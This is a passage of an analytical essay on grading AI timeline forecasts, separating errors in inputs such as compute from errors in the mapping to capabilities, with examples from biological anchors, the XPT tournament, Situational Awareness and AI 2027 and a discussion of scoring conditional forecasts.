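The forecasters had capability about right, at least as benchmarks measure it, but expected too little revenue growth. This suggests a second mapping, from what AI can do to what customers will pay for. The forecasters could not have worked out how many companies would buy coding tools from better forecasts of chips or training compute. They also overestimated at least one effect of AI on society, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

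Part of the trouble may be that benchmarks omit the abilities customers pay for. A small gain in reliability can make a coding agent worth buying without changing its test scores much. But test scores can also overstate a model's usefulness. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% time horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company that needs all of them done still has to employ people. METR's human experts also start with no knowledge of the software, and Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time.

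Revenue matters for longer forecasts because it pays for compute. An evaluator may find that a forecast for 2030 assumed too little spending and record an input error. But if the forecaster expected low spending because they expected low revenue, the original mistake was about how useful AI would be. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion for the same three companies. By July, Wiblin already expected more than $200 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

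### The tournament's benchmark questions

The XPT is harder to classify because its superforecasters underestimated both compute and AI capability, and their wrong compute inputs could in principle explain why their capability forecasts were too low.

The tournament asked about MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. It also asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what happened:

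| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four failures are not independent, since one surprise about language models could affect all of them. But the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real amount was 0.01 million.

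Earlier forecasts of the same benchmarks had already gone wrong over periods too short for compute to explain much of the error. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. Nearly all the rise came from one Google model, Minerva, which appeared a day before the deadline.

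The following year, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls pointing out at the time that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. The forecasters had thus predicted less progress in a year than combining existing models would have achieved. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

The superforecasters in the XPT made a similar mistake at first. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score, because they had missed the Minerva result, which was already public. A better estimate of future chip prices would not have corrected that mistake. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

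### Would correct compute have rescued these forecasts?

For MATH, whether a miss can be blamed on the inputs depends on which published relation the forecaster used. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of the language model GPT-2. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Extending that line to 40% takes another 26 tenfold increases, which is how the paper arrived at about 1e35 parameters.

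Knowing the correct compute would hardly have helped anyone who believed this trend. Even if developers had used the whole twentyfold difference in compute between the superforecasters' largest run (2.5e25 FLOP) and Grok 4 on a larger network, the trend would have implied a gain of less than two points. However, Hendrycks and colleagues did not treat the trend as a full forecast. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms, and they were largely right.

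From the summer of 2022, forecasters could use Google's Minerva results to derive a much steeper relation between compute and MATH score. Google reported about 43% for the 62-billion-parameter version and 50% for the 540-billion-parameter version, or roughly seven points for a tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated from the larger version's 2.5e24 FLOP, this relation gives 58% for 2024 with the superforecasters' own compute figure and 67% with Grok 4's. The best score was actually 94.8%, according to Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Using the right compute therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between the 58% estimate and the actual score.

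Better training methods account for much of the rest. OpenAI reported the 94.8% score for its reasoning model o1, while its conventional model GPT-4o had scored about 60%. The reasoning training probably added less than a fifth to the training compute, so a forecaster who predicted training compute perfectly would still have missed most of that jump.

Steinhardt's review of an earlier gain on MATH is consistent with this. Between mid-2022 and mid-2023, the record rose by 18 points to 69.6%. He attributes about six of those points to a larger and better-trained base model, and the rest mainly to OpenAI training the model on step-by-step solutions. His forecast was good, with the result at his 41st percentile, but he made two mistakes that pushed it in opposite directions. He forgot that larger models usually train on more text, and he did not consider that the next record holder might use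 less specialised mathematical text than Minerva.

MMLU depends more on scale, and Steinhardt found that its gains over the same year came mainly from larger models, so correct compute figures should help more here. However, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2e25 FLOP, slightly less than the superforecasters expected for the largest training run of 2024. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the 89.8% expected of an expert in every subject. The compute the superforecasters expected was therefore enough for most of the progress they thought unlikely, although correct figures might still have made them more confident of that progress.

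In 2022, no published relation connected compute with an Olympiad gold medal, so that forecast can't be re-run. Even for ordinary tests, a forecaster needs more than compute. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) predicted scores on a large collection of language tasks from model size and other details of each experiment.

The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model only partly explained their doubts about transformative AI, which also suggests that they were not reasoning mainly from compute. Hadshar found much the same in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, using a model by Epoch AI that derives the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. With the superforecasters' inputs, that model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with their own forecast of 3.75%.

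This is indirect evidence about the benchmark questions, because a person can doubt that AI will transform the economy and still expect it to pass exams. The tournament asked about compute and test scores separately. It did not ask what score participants would expect from a given amount of compute, and they rarely said so in their written reasons. Suppose one superforecaster expected a low MMLU score because training runs would stay small, and another because language models would stop improving at any size. Both could have given the same forecasts for compute and score, but knowing the correct compute would have fixed only the first one's score forecast.

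## How should a conditional forecast be scored?

If the tournament's organisers had asked each superforecaster for the probability of a very large training run by 2024 and the probability of a high MMLU score if such a run took place, they could have graded the two answers separately.

To grade a probability, an evaluator needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every incorrect report lowers it. The logarithmic score is strictly proper:

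score = log P(what happened)

With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave probability 1 to what happened scores 0. A probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, 0.1 scores −2.30, and 0 scores minus infinity.

Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score −0.61 by reporting 70% and −0.76 by reporting 90%. A rule that set the score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome would not be proper, because the same person would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a standard prediction market design, by the economist Robin Hanson, that uses the logarithmic score. A trader moves the market price to a new probability, receives the score for that probability and pays the previous trader's score.

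### Splitting the score

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

log P(input and outcome) = log P(input) + log P(outcome given input)

Log P(input) is the score for the input forecast, and log P(outcome given input) is the score for the mapping from input to outcome. The two add up exactly to the total log score, with no shared remainder of the kind left when an evaluator divides the years of error in a missed date between the input and the mapping. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper but does not split this way.

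In the following invented example, compute turns out high and the milestone arrives:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high compute | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the milestone if compute is high | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the milestone if it is not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall probability of the milestone | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score on compute | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| Score on the milestone, given high compute | −0.22 | −1.20 |
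| Total score | −1.83 | −1.71 |

A had the better mapping and B had the better input forecast, and B scored slightly better overall. An evaluator who saw only their overall probabilities, 0.24 for A and 0.22 for B, would rank A slightly ahead and conclude that the two forecasters reasoned similarly.

One outcome is weak evidence, though. If the true chance of the milestone under high compute was 0.3, as B said, A would still score better on the conditional part 30% of the time. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, A would have the better total score only about 5% of the time. AI forecasts seldom include that many independent questions.

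An evaluator can extend the split to algorithmic progress by scoring the forecast of compute first, then algorithmic efficiency given that compute, then the milestone given both.

### Conditions that fail or are only roughly met

If compute had stayed low, A would have scored better on compute, and the two would have tied on the milestone, since both gave it 0.1 in that case. Their disagreement about the milestone under high compute, 0.8 against 0.3, would not have been scored. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every condition that could occur, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that could not. An ordinary score gives forecasters a reason to answer honestly about a condition that might occur, even if it turns out not to, but it never penalises a wrong answer about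 an impossible condition.

Broad conditions cause a less obvious problem. "A training run of at least 1e26 FLOP" covers both a run of 1.1e26 and a run of 1e28. A forecaster who expected a run barely above the threshold would give the milestone a low probability. If the actual run used 1e28 FLOP and reached the milestone, the forecaster would lose points on the conditional part because of a mistake about compute. Narrower compute ranges reduce this problem, but the actual run is less likely to fall within any one of them. Stating the probability as a function of compute is better, because the evaluator can then use the value for the compute that developers actually used.

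### Seeing high compute and causing it

Investors pay for more compute when AI looks promising, so high compute is partly a sign that AI is going well. A forecast of what happens if compute is high is therefore different from a forecast of what would happen if someone made compute high.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods are promising. If they are, there is an 80% chance that compute will be high, and the milestone has a 60% chance with high compute and a 40% chance with low compute. If they are not, there is a 20% chance that compute will be high, and the milestone has a 20% chance with high compute and no chance with low compute.

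| | Milestone if compute is high | Milestone if compute is low |
|---|---|---|
| Compute follows investors' choices | 52% | 8% |
| Someone sets compute regardless of promise | 40% | 20% |

The gap is 44 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. A forecast based on the larger gap would overstate the effect of a government limit on compute. The historical record mostly tests forecasts like those in the upper row, because nobody sets compute at random.

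A forecast can also change its own outcome. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many COVID-19 infections leads a government to impose distancing, which prevents the infections. Separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right. But the usual scoring rules may still reward a dishonest answer, because the forecaster can influence which condition occurs and therefore which forecast is scored.

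### Forecasts without probabilities, and dates still to come

Many input forecasts are single numbers, such as Cotra's 4e26 FLOP for 2025. The logarithmic score can't be applied to a single number unless the evaluator adds a range of uncertainty that the forecaster never stated. Suppose one forecaster misses by 0.1 orders of magnitude and another by a full order. If the evaluator assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, their scores differ by about 2. With a standard deviation of one order, they differ by about 0.5. The more accurate forecaster scores better in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on the evaluator's assumption. Reporting the error in orders of magnitude is simpler and adds no assumption.

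An evaluator can partly score a forecast before its predicted date if the forecaster gave probabilities for several years. In Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive by January 2027, and a 50% chance by November 2027. If no such AI exists by January, he scores −0.11, which is almost no evidence against his forecast. If none exists by November, he scores −0.69. Lifland would lose much less by then because he gave a 50% chance by January 2030.

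### Conditional markets and question trees

A conditional prediction market cancels every trade and returns the money if its condition fails. Take a contract that costs 30 cents, pays $1 if the milestone arrives and counts only if compute is high. For a buyer,

expected profit = P(high compute) × [P(milestone if compute is high) − 0.30]

Anyone who puts the conditional probability above 30% should buy, however much compute they expect, so the price reflects only the mapping. The chance of high compute still affects how much a trader can earn. If that chance is 2%, a buyer with A's mapping expects a profit of only one cent per contract, and few people will tie up money for that.

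Forecasters may also have a reason to be dishonest when a market guides a decision. Hanson called these markets decision markets, according to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). An organisation opens one conditional market for each option and might then choose the option with the best forecast. If it chooses this way, no scoring rule always makes honesty the best strategy, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). A trader who forecasts poor results for a good option can stop the organisation from choosing it, so the false forecast is never tested. One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and raise the payments for those unlikely to be chosen. Forecasters may also care about the decision itself. For example, an engineer who wants a larger compute budget might have to forecast what it would achieve.

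The Forecasting Research Institute worked on choosing better conditions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events, each at least 10% likely, would most change their estimates, and turned the replies into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and of extinction with and without it. These estimates gave each question a value of information, which is the amount by which a forecaster expects learning the answer to change their view. A question has little value if it asks about an event that would change their view greatly but will almost certainly not happen.

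The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68% of the possible maximum, while a platform question about restrictions on compute scored 0.13%. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters. They measure how far people say they would update, not whether the update would be right.

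The trees do allow a test long before 2100. If an event happens in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues can check whether the forecasters change their estimates of extinction as they said they would. Failing this check would show that a forecaster didn't use the mapping they stated, but passing would show only that they were consistent, not that they were accurate. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the indicators to the public as conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't.

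### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) made a forecast about the mapping alone. He imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, so DeepMind could train AlphaStar's successor with 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. He then asked how likely transformative AI would be by the end of 2020.

He answered 90%, and said he would have answered 99% relying only on his own reasoning. He described five projects that such compute would allow. In one, developers train a brain-sized network on tens of thousands of video games. In another, they run a very large language model as a bureaucracy whose parts divide up tasks and check one another's work. A third repeats evolution in a simulated world, which would need about a millionth of the compute Cotra had estimated for evolution.

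Kokotajlo meant the question to test whether 1e35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. Cotra's median estimate of the requirement was about 1e35 FLOP, so her model implied an answer of roughly 50%. He estimated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. The question separates disagreement about compute requirements from disagreement about budgets or chips.

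Nobody can score the answers, because the condition was impossible. The closest real test would come when training runs reach the equivalent of 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 reached about 2e29 by that measure. If compute keeps growing fivefold and algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the largest run will reach 1e35 in about 2030. If transformative AI existed by then, Kokotajlo's 90% would get a log score of −0.11 and Cotra's 50% would get −0.69. If it didn't, they would get −2.30 and −0.69.

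The test would be inexact. In the thought experiment, every student also has a trillion times more compute for five years and might use it to discover better methods. And a threefold improvement in algorithms may not have the same effect as three times the compute.

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, advises people who keep being surprised by AI to "just start counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) summarizes his growth rates for effective compute as about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which means turning chatbots into agents. He linked effective compute to capability by analogy. GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been a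 jump from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, so a similar increase in effective compute should bring a similar jump. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

The inputs can be scored now, and they have held up well. Half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of 3.2, close to several estimates of algorithmic progress. For compute, his rate gives about 3e26 FLOP by mid-2025, starting from GPT-4's 2e25 in March 2023, and Grok 4 used roughly 5e26. The trend passes 1e27 by the end of 2026, and no developer has disclosed a training run that large.

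For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's Claude check the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence up to March 2026. The check found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast and benchmark results were broadly as expected, but AI that could join a company like a new colleague had not arrived. Revenue was also behind. The top company was earning at a rate of $60 billion a year, and Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026, which was still three months away.

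Because the inputs have stayed close to his assumptions, the end of 2027 will be an unusually fair test of the mapping. But "strikingly plausible" is not a probability, so the score depends on how the phrase is read. At 20%, the forecast would score −0.22 if it failed and −1.61 if it succeeded; at 60%, it would score −0.92 and −0.51.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence, in April 2025. A scenario gets a poor logarithmic score because every detail lowers its probability. Fifteen independent details that are each 70% likely have only a 0.5% chance of all coming true. The score would be useful only for comparing the scenario with a rival forecast of the same fifteen details.

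AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Some capabilities lagged. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

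The 65% comes from averaging over categories. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of them were about compute. The forecasters preferred the 65% figure because most of their uncertainty was about "what capability level a given amount of compute gets you". An evaluator who wants to judge the mapping from compute to capability should leave out the compute predictions.

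The evaluator also has to decide which version of a forecast to grade. METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central trajectory from the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error. The graph is the right standard for judging what readers learned, and the corrected trajectory for judging the model.

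By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%. They had removed some old predictions about benchmarks and compute, so the change in questions may explain part of the rise.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In both earlier gradings, AI's contribution to research had been behind schedule. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, which makes its log score worse than −3.2. Because the forecast covered only three months, the error is almost certainly in the mapping rather than the inputs. The score is provisional because METR would not have been surprised by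 a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The group did not make its dates conditional on the fastest technically feasible development until August 2026. Before then, some of the forecasters had ignored possible government slowdowns, although their documentation implied otherwise, so nobody can tell exactly which question they were answering with the older dates. The new condition is clearer but has no threshold, so if a milestone arrives late, people could argue about whether the condition was met.

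Two other forecasts went wrong in different places, one in an input and the other in the mapping from inputs to capabilities. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 scenario. It was close on AI agents and assistants, but he had wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024 and new factories to open faster than they did. He thought his claims about chips were too vague to score properly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his own March 2025 article. He had correctly expected four drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking, to keep working, but inferred capabilities for the end of 2026 that were too low. His mapping was too cautious over roughly the same period in which the mapping in *AI 2027* at first looked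 too fast.

### Progress under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, state both their input and their mapping. They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. Slower growth in compute then reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the result is a simple proportion:

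growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant c comes from OpenAI's record up to 2025. If compute growth falls by half, so does growth in time horizon.

The forecast takes its input from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years.

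Part of the mapping was also tested within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each family, the larger models used much the same algorithms as the smaller ones but more compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

Nobody can score the slowdown forecast before the slowdown starts, but we can already check its assumption that c is constant, and that assumption looks wrong. Whitfill and colleagues started with a time horizon that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and found that OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland now put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If c were constant, a four-month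 doubling time would require research compute to grow eightfold a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to less than double from 2024 to 2025, and cheaper chips cannot make up the difference. Something else, probably reasoning training, has raised the gain in time horizon for a given growth in compute. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress, but the size of the predicted delay is doubtful.

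Faster growth may also prevent the best-known part of the forecast from being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take just under four more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would get there by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Testing the effect of slower compute growth would then require longer tasks or higher reliability.

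The forecast is also conditional on there being no software-only singularity, meaning runaway progress in which AI improves its own software without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and labour does not. They show that including labour gives the same result if its growth slows along with compute growth. Such a slowdown is plausible for human labour, but AI researchers could become more productive even as compute growth slows, and METR's estimated speed-up suggests that AI labour already matters.

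The AI Futures Project's early 2026 grading includes a slowdown forecast with a much smaller delay. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and human labour moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is at most about a year, partly because the transition would come before slower growth had much time to accumulate. Because the project published dates with and without the slowdown, an evaluator can later use the version that matches what happened to compute and labour.

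## When is "only the inputs were wrong" an excuse?

Most forecasters name the faulty input only after a forecast has failed, when they have a motive to find one. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, gave separate dates in advance for a scenario in which compute growth slows.

For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics over almost 20 years and compared them with events. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, the experts rated the chances of three possible outcomes and barely did better than someone who gives each outcome a one-third chance. A New Yorker review excerpted by Big Think lists their usual explanations for wrong forecasts: the timing was slightly off, something improbable had happened, they had been almost right, or they had been wrong for the right reasons.

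Someone who makes a conditional forecast can also defend it by saying that its conditions were never met. Saying "only the inputs were wrong" defends a model in the same way. In his 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock followed experts as their conditional forecasts came true or failed. He examined how often those who were wrong used such defences, whether the defences preserved their confidence, and whether the defences were rational. Experts who strongly preferred simple, conclusive explanations were the most prone to overconfidence and to keeping their beliefs even when their forecasts failed.

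The excuse that only the inputs were wrong can be valid, but people use such excuses selectively. Tetlock's experts often argued that a near miss should not count against them, but almost none argued that someone else should be forgiven for predicting an event that did not happen. This evidence is about near misses rather than failed conditions, but the same bias can easily arise with inputs, because a forecaster who got the date right has no reason to check whether the inputs were right too.

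Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory. If the theory is right, an event has a 20% chance, and if it is wrong, the event has a 60% chance. When the event happens, Bayes' rule lowers the expert's confidence to 44%:

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

Tetlock's "foxes", who combine many small ideas, made about 59% of the change that the rule required, which would bring them to 55% in this example. His "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, made 19% of it, which would bring them to 65%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

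Tetlock tested the excuses. For example, some hedgehogs said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry, so he adjusted the scoring to allow for that. None of his adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

### Was the structure of biological anchors sound?

The best-known excuse of this kind for the biological anchors forecast comes from Alexander, not Cotra. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that she got the difficult parts right, since progress did come from compute and better algorithms did act as a multiplier on it. He says the forecast still failed because "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

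How much credit the model's structure deserves depends on which outcomes it ruled out. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* compares it to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy. Drake's own estimates implied anything from a thousand to 100 million. The commenter sees no error in the equation itself, but it would be true whatever the number turned out to be, so it deserves no credit for being right. Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's framework for a similar quality. He thinks it assumes so little that someone who believes data is the bottleneck can still use it by entering a higher compute requirement.

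Cotra also made claims that could have been wrong. She expected AI to keep improving fairly smoothly as compute grew. Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change that couldn't be expressed as a reduction in the compute needed, like the one that let engineers build aeroplanes in 1920 when nobody could in 1900. Alexander had seen no such change by early 2026, although his critics would count reasoning models as one. Cotra deserves some credit, because a prominent rival disagreed and the record so far mostly favours her.

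Alexander's evidence for the anchors themselves is weaker. He thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon was the length of a training example. A model trained on short examples might complete long tasks, as OpenAI's Dota 2 system did. Even Grok 4's training compute fell well short of Cotra's median requirement for the short-horizon anchor, so no disclosed training run has tested that anchor.

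Other defenders of the report blame a different part of it. One commenter considers biological anchors a flawed way of predicting timelines but better than the alternatives, and thinks its date was too late mainly because it left out the speed-up from AI that is not yet transformative. This omission is an error in the model, and Davidson tried to correct it. Alexander replies that the speed-up had barely begun by early 2026, so it cannot explain why AI was already ahead of the forecast. The omission may matter more from now on, given METR's recent estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

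### Could the method have led to the right date?

Yudkowsky thinks that correcting the inputs could not fix Cotra's report. He sums up his 2021 reply to her as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and adds that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. He sees no connection between the computation in brains, genomes or worms and the compute that a transformative model needs. Critics who agree with him point out that averaging several estimates helps only if each is a rough guess at the right quantity. Alexander answers that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the result. This doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

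The commenter who prefers biological anchors to rival methods defends the analogy with the brain by citing how similar comparisons between engineered and natural designs have done in other fields. He admits that the written evidence fills only eight pages. He would trust it more with an exact rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and the same comparison repeated for 1950 or 2000. Another participant objects that an argument this weak should hardly change anyone's mind, because people could produce equally weak arguments for any date. The first commenter replies that someone who starts with almost no opinion can learn a lot from even a poor estimate.

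Yudkowsky is right that the evidence for the anchors is thin, but faster growth makes that matter less. In the simplified calculation with Cotra's own inputs, the medians of the six anchors give dates from about 2028 to about 2077. With real inputs, they give dates from 2024 to about 2039 if current trends continue and algorithmic progress has no limit. A forecaster who knew the growth rates could have been very unsure how much compute transformative AI requires and still have expected it within a range of about 15 years. The method would fail completely only if the true requirement were far outside Cotra's range, or if no amount of compute were enough without a new idea.

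Yudkowsky also argued, and Alexander agrees, that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for faster ones and probably find some. Transformative AI should therefore arrive before the model's date whether or not deep learning succeeds quickly. This is a good reason to move the date earlier, but it doesn't establish by how much, and Cotra thought possible delays would roughly offset the effect of faster methods.

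The same standard applies to Yudkowsky's own forecasts. A commenter recalls that Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and that he suggested a date around 2028 in a December 2022 tweet. Both were partly jokes. The commenter reckons that Yudkowsky did better than Cotra if AI that could run the economy without people arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55%.

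Yudkowsky replies that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. But he also said that Cotra's date was too late, and many forecasters now agree. That claim was easier to get right than a specific date, since it would be correct whether transformative AI arrived in 2027 or 2045.

### Does only the final answer matter?

Some of Alexander's critics argue that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, and that a long report deserves no credit for its workings. This is a reasonable standard for anyone who relied on the date. Yudkowsky mainly objects that Open Philanthropy let such dates guide its funding and promoted them at the expense of better ones. The person who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk until 2022 disagrees, but his reply defends the decisions and doesn't excuse the forecast's error. He thinks people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts,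 and that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was already enough to motivate urgent action.

Final accuracy is a poor standard for choosing which model to use next. It would favour Mitchell's 1970 climate projection, in which two errors cancelled out, over models with better physics and worse emissions forecasts. Nobody can apply the standard to biological anchors yet, because transformative AI has not arrived, so critics who declare Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right are comparing both with current opinion.

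### Two ways to reach 2030

Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters must be starting with a feeling about the date and choosing numbers to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the reverse. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions still play a central role.

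Tetlock's findings on hindsight are a reason to be careful with anyone's memory of how they reached a view that later became popular. In this case, there is a written record from 2021, when Kokotajlo used a thought experiment about a trillion times more compute to argue that Cotra's requirement was too high.

Alexander also arrives at about 2030 by using better numbers, but this isn't independent support for the model, because he and Kokotajlo changed different numbers. Alexander corrected the growth rates, whereas Kokotajlo mainly disagreed with the compute requirement, which is part of the mapping.

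The two corrections, faster growth and a lower compute requirement, conflict. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, Cotra's growth rates give 2030 only if the requirement is about 2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, five orders of magnitude below hers. Grok 4 reached the equivalent of that in mid-2025, so anyone who made both corrections in full would have predicted transformative AI for 2025. Kokotajlo changed several parameters at once, so he probably lowered the requirement by less. But the more his date depended on a lower requirement, the less he could also have raised the growth rates without getting an earlier date.

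The model can give almost any date this century if its parameters can be chosen freely. The superforecasters' inputs gave a date around 2090. If someone else measures the inputs and nobody changes the requirement, the model gives a single date, which can be wrong. So "the model gives 2030 with better numbers" supports the model only if whoever chose the numbers did so without looking at the date. An evaluator can still move the medium-horizon date from 2036 to 2029 just by dropping Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress.

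Some readers suspect that Cotra worked backwards from a respectable date, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to stay near 2050. Alexander doubts this, because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and little freedom to pick another figure.

The simplified calculation gives him some support. If she had used that study's halving time of 16 months without lengthening it, the medium-horizon date would still have been 2045 with her limit in place. Without the limit, it would have moved from 2043 to about 2039. Her most openly subjective adjustment therefore changed the date by at most four years. She could still have been biased in choosing horizons or weights, where she had far more freedom and no data to constrain her choices.

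### One wrong parameter out of many

A single wrong parameter can be a serious fault, even in a model with dozens of them. Nostalgebraist warned that the complexity of Cotra's model was misleading, because the result might depend on only one or two parameters. The main example was Moore's law, but nostalgebraist also mentioned algorithmic progress, which Cotra admitted spending the least time on. Nostalgebraist did not object to the admission, but thought she had "spent time on the wrong things".

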